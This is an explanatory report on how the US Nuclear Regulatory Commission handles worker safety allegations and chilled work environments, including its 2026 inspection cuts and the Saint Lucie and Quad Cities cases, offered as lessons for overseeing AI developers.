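# Nuclear allegation programs and employee safety concerns as indicators for overseeing AI developers

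## How US nuclear regulation handles workers' safety concerns

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants and thousands of smaller users of radioactive material. Through its allegation program, NRC staff take safety concerns directly from people who work at these sites, look into them, and count them by site. When a site's count is unusual, the staff ask whether workers there have become afraid to raise concerns with their own managers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious safety risks, and an overseer could in principle count those reports for the same purpose. How well that would work depends partly on other features of the nuclear system, including a legal ban on retaliation and inspectors who can visit a site and ask what explains its count.

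### Where a worker can take a concern

The company that holds a plant's NRC licence, the licensee, is primarily responsible for the plant's safety. Inspectors see only samples of the work. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* calls workers' knowledge and experience the first line of defense against accidents.

Suppose a technician sees a colleague record a failed pump test as a pass. The technician can tell a supervisor or enter the problem in the corrective action program, the company's system for logging faults, ranking them and tracking repairs. Many sites also have an employee concerns program within the company but outside the chain of command. The technician can also contact the NRC by hotline, email or letter, or talk to one of the resident inspectors the agency stations at every operating plant.

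Whether people use these routes depends on what they expect to happen next. The NRC calls a workplace a safety-conscious work environment (SCWE, pronounced "skwee") if people there feel free to raise safety concerns, with their managers and with the NRC, without fear of retaliation. An SCWE is one part of safety culture, the shared values and behaviour that determine how far an organisation puts safety ahead of competing goals such as output. People often treat the two terms as synonyms, and the NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) tries to clear up the confusion. The difference matters for anyone counting concerns, because a plant where staff report freely but managers put off the repairs has a working SCWE and a poor safety culture.

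A chilling effect is an event or decision that makes workers think the company discourages or suppresses safety concerns. When it spreads beyond one person to a group, shift or department, the NRC calls it a chilled work environment. Retaliation is the obvious cause, but the agency's current inspection guidance, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), also tells inspectors to look for thin staffing and heavy overtime, workers who keep quiet because a new issue would add to their own workload, and earlier problems that nobody properly fixed. Workers in the last two situations stop reporting concerns even though they may not be afraid of anyone.

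### What happens to an allegation

The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), also known as Management Directive 8.8, sets the rules for handling allegations. It defines an allegation as an unverified claim of "impropriety or inadequacy associated with NRC-regulated activities." One allegation may contain several concerns. Allegations don't have to meet a minimum level of seriousness, so a count of them will include some that are trivial or wrong.

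The count of allegations also includes concerns that did not come from workers. Members of the public can make allegations, and NRC staff can record one based on a newspaper report or social media post. Staff also normally log suspected wrongdoing as an allegation when the licensee's management reports it, or when NRC inspectors find it and the agency's investigators take it on. The count excludes complaints about NRC employees, which go to the agency's inspector general, and concerns about companies that a state regulates under an agreement with the NRC, which go to that state.

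Any NRC employee may receive an allegation. The employee who takes the call tries to get enough detail to judge how serious the matter is, asks for the caller's name and contact details, and passes everything to an allegation coordinator. The coordinator enters the allegation in a database that tracks it until it is closed. Nothing is off the record, and staff tell callers this if they ask. Callers may remain anonymous, but the employee will note the number shown on caller ID and tell them so.

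The coordinator then convenes an Allegation Review Board, which decides how much effort each allegation needs and who should do the work. The board can order a technical review or an inspection, ask the NRC's Office of Investigations to examine suspected deliberate wrongdoing, refer the matter to another agency, or decide that no action is necessary. It can also send the licensee a request for information, which in practice asks the company to look into the concern and report back. If an allegation suggests an immediate danger, the NRC contacts the licensee at once.

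Requests for information are the most contested step. The directive tells staff to use them whenever possible and appropriate. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, objected in a letter to the NRC that a licensee has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management's failures. It argued that a worker who went to the regulator probably had a reason for not relying on the company, and that the NRC can subpoena witnesses while the company cannot. The objection is strongest when the concern is about managers. Asking the company first is reasonable for a technical fault, because the company has the drawings, the equipment and the legal duty to make the repair. The decision to ask the company also affects the statistics, because the company's own inquiry can strongly influence whether the NRC treats a claim as substantiated, meaning true in whole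 or in part.

When the evaluation ends, the NRC sends the worker a closure letter with its conclusions, and the worker can write back to dispute them. The agency has set itself a goal of finishing within six months, but its staff apply that goal only to allegations that are not complex and involve neither wrongdoing nor discrimination. If a case takes longer, the agency also aims to send the worker a progress report every 180 days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*.

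The NRC tries to keep the worker's name from the employer throughout its handling of an allegation. Only staff who need the name receive it. The agency neither confirms nor denies to a licensee that a particular person came forward, and inspectors write up the problem without mentioning that an allegation prompted them to look. NRC staff must explain the limits of this protection to the worker. The agency may have to release a name under a court order or the Freedom of Information Act, to deal with an urgent safety issue, or to pursue a wrongdoing investigation. The NRC normally does not investigate a retaliation complaint if the worker insists on confidentiality, because investigators cannot ask a company why it dismissed someone without identifying that person.

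### The law against retaliation

Two sets of rules prohibit retaliation, and a worker can use both at once. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 lets a worker complain to the Department of Labor, which can order a personal remedy such as reinstatement or back pay. The worker has 180 days to file, starting from the retaliation or from learning of it, whichever came first. The NRC's rule for reactors, 10 CFR 50.7, lets the agency take enforcement action against the company, including fines, but the NRC cannot get workers their jobs back.

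Before the NRC takes up a retaliation complaint, its staff use a four-part test to check for a prima facie showing, which means facts that would support an inference of retaliation if nobody rebutted them.

1. The worker engaged in protected activity. This includes telling the employer or the NRC about a possible violation, refusing to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out that it is unlawful, and testifying before Congress.
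2. The employer knew about the protected activity.
3. The employer took an adverse action, which the NRC defines as an adverse change to the pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment.
4. The protected activity was at least part of the reason for that action.

A worker who passes the test can choose mediation with the employer instead of an investigation. The two sides aim to settle within 90 days of agreeing to mediate, while the 180-day limit at the Department of Labor keeps running. If they settle, the NRC will generally not investigate the complaint or take enforcement action over it. Settling is often better for the worker, but it leaves open whether the company retaliated, so a count of proven cases will miss some real ones.

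Violations are hard to prove in any event. In 2020 the NRC cited and fined the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, for four violations of the employee protection rule. In November 2021 a licensing board ruled for TVA on three of the four as a matter of law, and the agency then withdrew the entire action, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021). One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates why a regulator might want evidence about the general climate at a site as well as about individual dismissals.

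The NRC's policy on that climate grew out of criticism of how the agency dealt with retaliation. In 1993, the Commission set up a team to reassess its protection of workers who raised concerns. The recommendations in the team's January 1994 report, NUREG-1499, included a formal policy statement. The Commission published a draft in February 1995 and the final version, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), in May of the following year.

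Some commenters thought the draft policy statement too prescriptive and feared that the NRC was introducing new requirements without going through rulemaking. Others thought a policy statement unnecessary if the agency would just punish companies that retaliated. Some also worried that the draft would discourage workers from coming to the NRC, because it told them to go to their employer first. The Commission softened that passage, but it still expects workers normally to inform their employer before or when they contact the NRC. It also stated explicitly that licensees need not set up an employee concerns program or any other alternative channel.

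The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects every licensee and contractor to maintain a safety conscious work environment (SCWE), although, as it wrote in 2005, this is "not required by regulation." In 2004 it denied a 1999 petition for a rule on SCWE training for managers. A company therefore commits a violation if it dismisses an engineer for reporting a fault, but not merely because engineers in one of its departments have stopped reporting faults. To address that silence, the NRC has to rely on questions, inspections and letters.

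### How the NRC assesses a work environment

Since 2000 the NRC has rated operating reactors under its Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors check seven areas, called cornerstones, such as the systems that respond to an accident, emergency preparedness and physical security. They grade each significant shortcoming by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. Licensees also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, which have their own colour thresholds. Results worse than green determine a plant's place in a table called the Action Matrix, which sets how much extra inspection the plant gets.

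Allegations are not one of the scored indicators, so a high number of them cannot move a plant to a worse column of the Action Matrix. The NRC uses them less formally. An official called the Agency Allegation Advisor analyses trends and briefs the regional offices before the review meetings where they discuss each plant's safety-conscious work environment. NRC managers also tell resident inspectors about open allegations and past trends at their site. This seems sensible, because plant managers would have a strong reason to discourage allegations if they counted against the plant's score.

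The process also treats the work environment as one of three cross-cutting areas, alongside human performance and problem identification and resolution. Weaknesses in these areas can cause problems in any cornerstone. Inspectors may assign a cross-cutting cause to a finding when they document it, and if several findings have related causes, the NRC may formally raise the pattern with the licensee.

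Findings of that kind reveal little about whether workers are afraid to raise concerns, and the most direct way to find out is to ask them. The guidance on problem identification lists suggested interview questions, including whether workers feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, whether they know of anyone who hesitated, how management reacts when a safety concern means missing a production goal, and whether they are confident that the employee concerns program will keep their names confidential. Inspectors should talk mostly to non-supervisors from different departments and levels of experience, and to contractors who have worked at the site for at least six months. Focus groups must keep each level of supervision separate, and only an inspector trained in the method may run one.

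Before choosing whom to question and how widely, inspectors review the company's staff surveys, the records of its employee concerns program and the NRC's allegation data. The NRC also lists signs of a problem with the work environment, including several people in one work group who hesitate to raise concerns with certain managers, an open chilling effect letter, and allegations that have jumped or are far above the industry average. The same guidance warns that a department that logs few problems of its own may have set its threshold for reporting too high. The agency therefore treats both very high and very low numbers as reasons to ask questions, although the high numbers count allegations made to the regulator and the low ones count entries in the company's own system.

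If the answers are worrying, the inspectors consult their regional managers. The regional administrator can approve a special follow-up inspection under IP 93100, a separate procedure that covers only the work environment. The NRC can also send the licensee a request for information about the work environment in a particular group. The most serious step is a chilling effect letter, in which the agency publicly tells the company that its work environment is chilled and that it must correct this. Since no regulation requires a safety conscious work environment, much of the letter's force comes from the publicity and the inspections that follow.

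### What changed in 2026

The NRC added these checks over time, partly in response to poor work environments at plants such as Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio. It strengthened the problem-identification procedure in 2003 after Davis-Besse and added safety culture to it in 2006. In 2026 it scaled back part of this work. Congress had told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to make its inspections more efficient, and a May 2025 executive order directed it to remove unnecessary burdens from the Reactor Oversight Process.

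In January 2026 the Commission decided that inspectors should label the cause of a finding only by its cross-cutting area, and no longer by a specific aspect within that area, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). SCWE has three aspects: the company's policy against retaliation, its alternative process for raising concerns, and the free flow of information. A finding will still show that the work environment contributed, but not which of these aspects was involved. This probably loses little information, because there are only three aspects and the inspector's written account remains. The Commission also told the staff to reconsider how many findings it takes to establish a cross-cutting theme, or to propose another objective test. It said nothing specific about SCWE. Three of the five commissioners approved the wider package of changes only in part, according to the NRC's *Commission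 Voting Record* (2026).

The more important decision came in March 2026, when the Commission approved, with amendments, a staff proposal to reduce baseline inspection, the minimum that every plant receives. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed a 38 percent cut, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. Hours for the group of procedures that includes problem identification would fall by about half, from 327 to 165. The staff cited 25 years of improvement, over which the yearly number of events that could have led towards a serious accident had dropped by roughly 60 percent and unplanned shutdowns since 2020 were at about half their early rate. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives 38 percent as the overall figure.

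One of the amendments changed the inspection that had covered the work environment, in which a team of four visited each plant every two years to examine how it found and fixed problems. The staff wanted to send a team only when there was cause for concern. The Commission kept the regular visits, but its March *Staff Requirements* (2026) made them every three years, cut the team to two people and limited the subject to the corrective action program. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, describes this as a reduction from four areas to one. Reviews of whether information flows freely, of operating experience and of company audits became optional annual samples. Under the NRC's *Guidance for Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Reports* (2026), the team's report has had to assess only the corrective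 action program since July 2026.

The NRC's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision* includes an alternative that would have kept the safety conscious work environment (SCWE) on the inspection schedule. It called for a full team visit every four years and a smaller visit at the midpoint, which would have covered both the corrective action program and the SCWE. The current procedure still lists confirming that licensees have an SCWE among its objectives, but it provides only that inspectors "may" evaluate it. The staff's position is that resident inspectors will continue to monitor the SCWE in their daily work or through the optional sample, and that IP 93100 remains available if needed.

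The main evidence for cutting back the team visits was that none of them had produced a white finding in ten years. Inspectors made 972 findings under the problem-identification procedure in that period, more than under any other, and the twelve white ones all came from outside the team visits. This is a fair argument about equipment and repairs but a weaker one about the work environment, because an interview in which five mechanics say they no longer trust their supervisor does not usually lead to a white finding, or to any finding at all. The NRC staff listed as one drawback that less inspection could delay the discovery of early signs of decline. They also raised the threshold for documenting green findings, and acknowledged that having fewer of them may affect the handling of cross-cutting issues, which relies on labels attached to findings.

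Where a region does not choose the optional sample, nobody has to interview workers on a fixed schedule about fear of raising concerns, so the NRC will probably depend more on resident inspectors and on workers who choose to bring it allegations. By December 2028, the NRC staff plans to finish reviewing how well the new program works.

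## What a count of concerns measures

A safety concern enters the statistics only if a worker notices a problem, decides to tell someone, and picks a channel that somebody is counting. The count for any one channel is therefore a product of three factors:

count = problems noticed × share of them that workers report anywhere × share of those reports that go to this channel

When the count of concerns doubles, workers may be noticing twice as many problems. They may also have become more willing to speak up, or have lost patience with their managers and started calling the regulator. The count alone does not show which of these happened. Workers also don't notice every problem that exists, and a tired or badly trained crew will miss faults that a good one would catch.

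The NRC ran into this difficulty in the 1990s. *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation* (Lieberman, Greeves and colleagues, 1994) included a study in which the research contractor Battelle warned that a company's existing records might be unreliable or invalid measures of its climate. The agency later considered adopting a standard set of warning signs, including allegation counts. In *Safety-Conscious Work Environment* (1997), its request for public comment on the idea, the NRC conceded that a relatively high number of allegations from one site "can be ambiguously interpreted."

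### Three invented firms

The figures below are invented. They describe three firms of equal size over one year, on the simplifying assumption that workers report each problem at most once.

| | Healthy | Deteriorating | Silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems noticed | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Internal reports | 90 | 120 | 60 |
| External reports | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Problems never reported | 8 | 60 | 237 |
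| Share of problems that workers report | 92% | 70% | 21% |
| External reports per 100 internal | 2.2 | 16.7 | 5.0 |

An overseer would normally see only the internal and external reports, and often only the external ones. The silenced firm has three external reports and the healthy one has two, so they look nearly the same on that measure. The silenced firm also has the fewest internal reports, so an overseer who takes fewer concerns as good news would rank it best, although its workers are keeping quiet about 237 problems.

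Suppose the three columns describe one firm in three successive years. External reports rise from 2 to 20, then fall to 3, while conditions get steadily worse. An overseer who watched the whole sequence would get a warning in the second year but might relax in the third. One who started counting in the third year, as could easily happen under a new reporting scheme, would get no warning.

External reports rose tenfold between the first year and the second, mostly because workers took a larger share of their reports outside the firm. That share grew by a factor of about 6.6, while the number of problems workers noticed only doubled and they reported a smaller share of them.

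### Why workers stay quiet or leave

An article from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, cites evidence that apathy may be a more common reason for silence than fear. Workers who doubt that speaking up will change anything see little point in doing it, and some of them leave. Apathy and fear both lower the count of concerns, but they need different remedies. A ban on retaliation can reduce fear, but it does little for a technician whose last three reports are still in a backlog.

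Research on "employee voice" is mostly about what employees tell their superiors, rather than what they tell regulators. *Employee Voice and Silence*, Psych Safety's summary of a 2022 review of 158 papers, reports that the reviewer, Morrison, defined voice as informal, voluntary upward communication aimed at improvement, and excluded external whistleblowing. The findings therefore apply most directly to internal reports. They do not settle whether people who give up on their managers then go to the regulator, as in the deteriorating firm, or to nobody, as in the silenced one.

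The usual terms for the choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation getting worse can complain (voice) or leave (exit), and loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain. Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would also have been the most persistent critics.

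A count can fall because employees leave, even if no one is discouraging reports. If ten experienced engineers had made half of the deteriorating firm's 140 reports and all ten resigned, reports would fall to about 70 until their replacements learned what to look for. An overseer would therefore want turnover figures alongside the count, although turnover can also be high because a competitor pays better. The NRC's 2005 guidance suggests interviewing departing employees, since they may mention concerns they were not comfortable raising while they worked there.

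### Further measures, and how each can mislead

The 2005 guidance suggests comparing the number and trend of allegations made to the NRC with those of concerns raised inside the company. In the invented example, the deteriorating firm stands out clearly, with about 17 external reports per 100 internal ones, compared with 2 at the healthy firm.

The ratio of external to internal reports works much less well for the silenced firm, because the division cancels out both the number of problems and the overall willingness to speak. The ratio then depends only on which channel people choose once they decide to report. If the silenced firm's workers had made 45 internal reports and one external one, its ratio would have equaled the healthy firm's. Its actual ratio of 5 rests on three reports, and the healthy firm would have exceeded it if three more of its workers had happened to call the regulator.

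The ratio also depends on what is counted in the denominator. It will be far lower if the denominator is a corrective action program's log of every dripping valve than if it is the few dozen serious complaints made to an employee concerns program, so two sites are comparable only if they count the same things. The NRC's 1997 notice would have given most weight to a rise in technical allegations accompanied by low or falling use of the company's own channels. Neither troubled firm in the example fits that pattern neatly when compared with the healthy one. The deteriorating firm has more internal reports as well as more external ones, and the silenced firm has fewer internal reports but almost the same number of external ones.

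The share of concerns raised anonymously should rise as workers become more afraid, and the 2005 guidance lists it as a possible indicator. But the share also rises when a company opens a convenient anonymous hotline, and it falls when the most frightened workers stop reporting. In a team of four, a worker may not bother with anonymity because the details of the complaint would identify them.

Complaints of retaliation are more direct evidence, and the 1997 notice listed a sustained high number of them as a warning sign. But managers can only retaliate against people who have raised concerns or are suspected of it, so there may be few complaints where fear has already silenced most people. The number can also rise for innocent reasons. *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments* (Callan, 1997), a paper from the head of the NRC's staff to its commissioners, includes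 an attached letter from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. NEI argued that layoffs can sharply increase discrimination complaints even at a site with a good work environment. This seems right, since a laid-off worker who once raised a concern has a reason to suspect retaliation and a legal deadline for filing a complaint.

The share of concerns that investigators substantiate is hard to interpret. A high share could mean that the site has many real problems, or that workers are afraid to speak up without proof. A low share could mean that workers are comfortable reporting a hunch, or that investigators aren't trying very hard. A site where workers report concerns freely might well have a lower substantiated share than one where they are afraid to.

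Repeat reports of the same problem suggest that the first report did not lead to action, and the 2005 guidance also treats the backlog and age of open concerns as evidence of inaction. However, five people may report the same leak because they all trust the system, and workers who have given up on it do not repeat their reports.

All of these measures cover only the people who still report. To learn about the others, an overseer needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to come forward. One option, suggested in the 2005 guidance, is to compare the significant problems that staff identified with those that outside bodies found or that revealed themselves, for instance when a pump failed. Many of the silenced firm's 237 unreported problems would eventually turn up in one of these ways. But this evidence may come late, it depends on how hard outsiders look, and it doesn't distinguish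 workers who missed a problem from workers who saw it and kept quiet.

Surveys can reach silent workers sooner. Battelle recommended interviews and focus groups at two plants to develop the questions, then an anonymous questionnaire for the whole workforce at six plants with widely differing records of harassment complaints. It estimated that this would cost $125,000 to $150,000, plus $15,000 to $20,000 for each additional plant. It also warned that surveys rely on people to describe their own unobserved behaviour, and that people are reluctant to admit to anything others would disapprove of. Another weakness it listed is that a long series of questions on one topic can hint at the answers the survey's sponsor wants.

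Survey results also depend on who runs the survey. Callan (1998), in *Proposed Options for Assessing a Licensee's Safety Conscious Work Environment*, told the commissioners that bias can enter in administering a survey as well as in designing it, and that some workers who had brought allegations might refuse to take part in a survey run by their employer. If those workers drop out, the results will make the work environment look better than it is. A regulator that orders surveys only after trouble has started also has no earlier results to compare them with. NEI added that a survey taken just after layoffs would mostly record workers' anger at the time.

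The NRC concluded in 2005 that no single indicator is enough and that no absolute measurement shows an environment to be unhealthy. It recommended watching trends in several indicators at once. For the silenced firm, the most useful combination is probably few reports along with poor survey answers, or few reports along with many problems discovered in other ways. A low number of reports is reassuring only if the other evidence is good.

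### What a penalty does to the count

If a regulator fined any firm with more than ten external reports a year, the deteriorating firm would have to cut ten of its twenty to avoid the fine. Its managers could fix equipment and regain their workers' trust, which is slow and expensive, or they could let workers know that calling the regulator puts everyone's bonus at risk. Internal counts are even easier to reduce. A manager can log a safety concern as a personnel matter, merge five concerns into one, or persuade a worker to settle a concern in conversation instead of filing it.

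A penalty on the ratio would instead give managers a reason to inflate the number of internal reports. If the deteriorating firm encouraged its staff to log 880 trivial items, it would solve no problems but would have 1,000 internal reports and a ratio of 2 per 100, slightly better than the healthy firm's.

NEI made a version of this argument in its 1997 letter. It wrote that if the NRC treated allegations as a bad sign, companies would suffer for having workers who freely contacted the agency, and the higher stakes might discourage those workers from doing so. NEI had an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, and it was making a prediction rather than reporting a case. But economists have reached similar conclusions with formal models.

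*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* analyses a game in which an overseer relies on reports from a potential whistleblower to decide when to act against a wrongdoer, who can threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the overseer acts. If the overseer intervenes only after a report, the wrongdoer can infer from any intervention that the whistleblower probably talked. The wrongdoer can then target threats precisely, and an overseer who responds too readily to reports stops receiving them. Routine visits help because they give inspectors a reason to be on site that doesn't depend on a report. By the same logic, the NRC's 2026 cuts to scheduled interviews about the work environment could make it riskier to bring an allegation, since a special visit on that subject is now stronger evidence of a complaint.

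Heavier punishment can also make reports less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a boss who may abuse several subordinates. When the punishment is severe, a boss who has abused one worker has more reason to leave the others alone, so the victim can expect less support from colleagues. Workers are also more willing to report if others will. Together these effects can make reports almost worthless as evidence and abuse common, and one of the remedies in the model is a lighter punishment. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds that the same can happen when a court adds up accusations to judge whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offence, which closely resembles penalising a company for its total number of complaints. Both models assume that people act strategically, and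 they concern abuse by a boss rather than technical safety problems. They are good evidence that a penalty can backfire, but they don't show how often this happens.

Rewards can distort a count too. The NRC's 1997 proposal would have let the agency order a troubled company to keep paying any worker who alleged retaliation while the company, and then the Department of Labor, investigated the claim. NEI objected that workers who expected to be disciplined could raise a concern first to protect their pay. The NRC's staff gave potential abuse by employees as one reason for dropping the proposal.

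The obvious response is to use the count only to prompt questions, and the NRC largely did so. Almost all of the 31 comments on its proposal, including those from both NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists, opposed new requirements, and the NRC (1998) announced that it had withdrawn the plan. Its staff still wanted to watch the same indicators, but to use them to inform case-by-case judgments. When companies later feared that inspectors would turn the 2005 guidance into a checklist, the NRC replied that it would not use the guidance to assess their performance, although it would continue to review allegation data.

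If a high count leads to a conversation rather than an automatic fine, managers gain much less by suppressing reports, and a company with a good explanation, such as recent layoffs or a newly advertised hotline, can give it. Managers still have some incentive to suppress reports, because questions can lead to interviews across the site and eventually to a public chilling effect letter. Even so, starting with a conversation seems the better way to use such an ambiguous number.

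The main drawback is that the regulator may not follow up. Callan admitted in 1998 that NRC staff had not fully or consistently followed their guidance on assessing work environments, and that they had been reluctant to do so partly because no regulation covered the subject directly. A regulator can guard against this by deciding in advance how unusual a count must be before its staff have to look into it.

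## NRC allegation counts and the rule that triggers a review

Each year, NRC staff count the allegations from inside each nuclear site and compare the count with a threshold that depends on the site's size. If the count is above the threshold, they examine the work environment more closely. Two of the 54 operating sites crossed it in 2024. Inspectors found a chilled work environment in one department at Saint Lucie in Florida and an adequate environment at Quad Cities in Illinois.

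### The 2024 figures

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 gives a total of 261 allegations about reactors, users of radioactive material and their suppliers, down from 268 in 2023. The yearly total fell from 2015 until 2021, when it began to rise. The number of separate concerns in those allegations fell by 12 percent in 2024.

Discrimination, the NRC's word for retaliation, was the largest single category of reactor concerns. Wrongdoing (deliberate or careless violations) was larger if one includes falsified records and counterfeit parts. Chilling effect concerns came third. There were 40 percent fewer of them than in 2023, and 79 percent came from plants in the NRC's south-eastern region.

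The companies reported 48 percent of the wrongdoing concerns, usually after investigating their own staff. Those reports are weak evidence of whether workers trust their managers, so the NRC counts only allegations from onsite sources when it judges a work environment. Onsite sources are current and former employees and contractors, plus anonymous callers, whom the NRC assumes to be site workers. Its table for operating reactors lists 155 onsite allegations in 2024, about three-fifths of the total.

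Between 2020 and 2024 the NRC substantiated 18 to 26 percent of reactor allegations a year, with a peak in 2023 and a return to 18 percent in 2024. For other users of radioactive material, the figure was 39 percent in 2024. By the end of April 2025 the agency had not substantiated any retaliation concerns from 2024. That is weak evidence about how much retaliation occurred, because most of the cases that warranted investigation were still open. Of the reactor retaliation complaints, 41 percent had passed the prima facie test. The NRC had closed about a quarter of those, and in 83 percent of the closed cases the worker had withdrawn the complaint before the agency reached a conclusion.

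### The screening rule

Sites with more workers tend to produce more allegations, so the NRC sets a higher threshold for reviewing them. It calculates the threshold by multiplying the calendar year's median number of onsite allegations per operating site by a factor that rises with the number of reactors at the site. In 2024 the median was three.

| Site | Multiple of the median | Threshold in 2024 | Lowest count that crosses it |
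|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 | 6.75 | 7 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14 |

Saint Lucie had 20 onsite allegations, Quad Cities had 11, and Sequoyah, in Tennessee, had 8. All three plants have two reactors. Harris, a one-reactor plant in North Carolina, had 6 and would have crossed the threshold for a review with one more.

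The rule leaves some room for judgment. It doesn't cover cases where a site's number of reactors and number of workers put it in different rows. Saint Lucie has two reactors, but only about 425 people work there on an average day, according to a company fact sheet cited by The Tributary, a Florida news outlet. This made no difference at Saint Lucie, where the count was far above both thresholds. It could have mattered at Sequoyah, because a count of 8 crosses the threshold for a small site. The staff also make allowances for sites where a large project has temporarily increased the workforce.

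The median is a bigger problem, because the published figures give a median of three only if one leaves out the eight operating sites that had no onsite allegations. They may have been left out because the NRC's *Statistics on Allegations* page lists a company only if it received allegations in the relevant category. With those eight sites included, the median is two and the thresholds fall to 4.5, 6 and 9. Six sites would then have crossed a threshold instead of two. The additional four are Sequoyah, Harris, Columbia in Washington state and Davis-Besse in Ohio.

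The NRC does not screen every company it regulates this way. It publishes no figures by company for most users of radioactive material, because an employer with a small workforce could work out who had complained. It does publish figures for nuclear fuel facilities, but none received enough allegations in 2024 to show a pattern.

### Saint Lucie

In 2024 the NRC received 20 onsite allegations about Florida Power & Light's Saint Lucie nuclear plant, well above the two to five it received each year from 2020 to 2023. The count rose each quarter until the last one. Employees made three-quarters of the allegations and contractors about a fifth. Only 4 percent were anonymous, although The Tributary described them as anonymous complaints. The workers raised ten concerns about a chilling effect, six about retaliation and five about the corrective action program. Most of the problems were in the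 operations department, which runs the reactors.

Two NRC teams assessed the work environment that year and reached opposite conclusions. One team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection during a routine inspection that ended in June 2024. It found that they felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, although most were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the employee concerns program. The other team, led by a safety culture specialist, interviewed about 75 people in operations. It concluded that senior managers' behaviour had chilled the department and that most operators would not use their chain of command to raise a nuclear safety concern.

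The Tributary, which investigated the case with the Tampa Bay Times, reports from the inspection records that workers knew of several incidents in which senior managers' reactions to safety concerns could have looked like retaliation. Some workers were too scared to file an anonymous complaint online because the company might record their IP addresses, so they went through a union representative instead.

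Both teams may well have been right, since fear can be confined to one department. But if the NRC had sent only the first team, it would have concluded that Saint Lucie had a sound environment. The second team had a larger sample and looked at the right department, operations, which the allegations had pointed to. The 2026 cuts have since reduced the time budgeted for each routine team visit from about 250 hours, the figure in the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2023), to between 64 and 81 hours.

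The count does seem to have led to the discovery. According to The Tributary, NRC officials told Florida Power & Light that they began inspecting its safety culture because of the spike in reports. The inspection began before the year was over, when nobody could yet have calculated that year's median. The staff had therefore already picked out the site from its rising count by the time the formal rule identified it.

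The plant's official ratings gave no such warning. In April 2025 the NRC concluded that Saint Lucie had "operated safely throughout 2024" (NRC, 2025). A company spokesperson told The Tributary that the plant was rated green, the NRC's best rating, and that inspectors had cited no violations over the chilled environment because the company was already correcting it. The NRC sent no chilling effect letters that year, to Saint Lucie or anyone else. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the reporters that green ratings mean less than they should because inspectors are discouraged from escalating their findings.

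Inspectors also found two mechanical problems that managers had left unaddressed for years, one of which led to an emergency shutdown. The Tributary reported that shutdowns rose in 2024 along with the allegations. A consultant to Florida's consumer advocate said that job cuts of about a quarter in recent years had strained the safety culture. The company called the testimony conjecture and said it had moved many of the jobs to its corporate level. Allegations at this plant rose at the same time as other problems, but one case isn't enough to establish that fear among operators causes breakdowns, or that short staffing causes both.

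NRC inspectors reviewed the company's corrective actions in December 2024. They returned in March 2025, spoke to 29 people, most of them from operations, and found no new safety culture issues. Onsite allegations fell to 2 in 2025, with 2 more in the first half of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*. The NRC (2026) again reported only green findings for 2025 and kept the plant under normal oversight.

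Allegations could have fallen from 20 to 2 because managers had regained the operators' trust or because the operators had given up on the regulator. The March interviews favour the first explanation. They are moderately good evidence because the inspectors spoke mostly to people in the affected department, but there were far fewer interviews than in 2024, and they took place only a few months after the problems were at their worst.

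### Quad Cities

Onsite allegations at Quad Cities rose less, from 3 in 2023 to 11 in 2024. Of the 11, eight came from employees, two from contractors and one from an anonymous source. They arrived at a steady rate through the year, and more of them concerned the security department than any other. Only one alleged a chilled work environment, and it was too vague for the NRC to evaluate.

In late 2024 inspectors spoke to 179 people from operations, engineering, radiation protection, maintenance and security in interviews and focus groups. They judged the environment adequate. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* indicates that, by May 2026, the agency had not substantiated any of the 2024 allegations. At Saint Lucie, by contrast, it had substantiated at least one concern in 7 of the 21 allegations it received in 2024 from all outside sources.

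The subject of the allegations distinguished the two plants better than any comparison with internal reports would have. Both companies' employee concerns programs also received more concerns in 2024, in operations at Saint Lucie and overall at Quad Cities, so neither plant's workers had simply switched from internal to external reporting. But Saint Lucie had ten chilling effect concerns, while Quad Cities had one. Saint Lucie's program also received no retaliation complaints while the NRC received six, which suggests that workers did not trust the company with those complaints.

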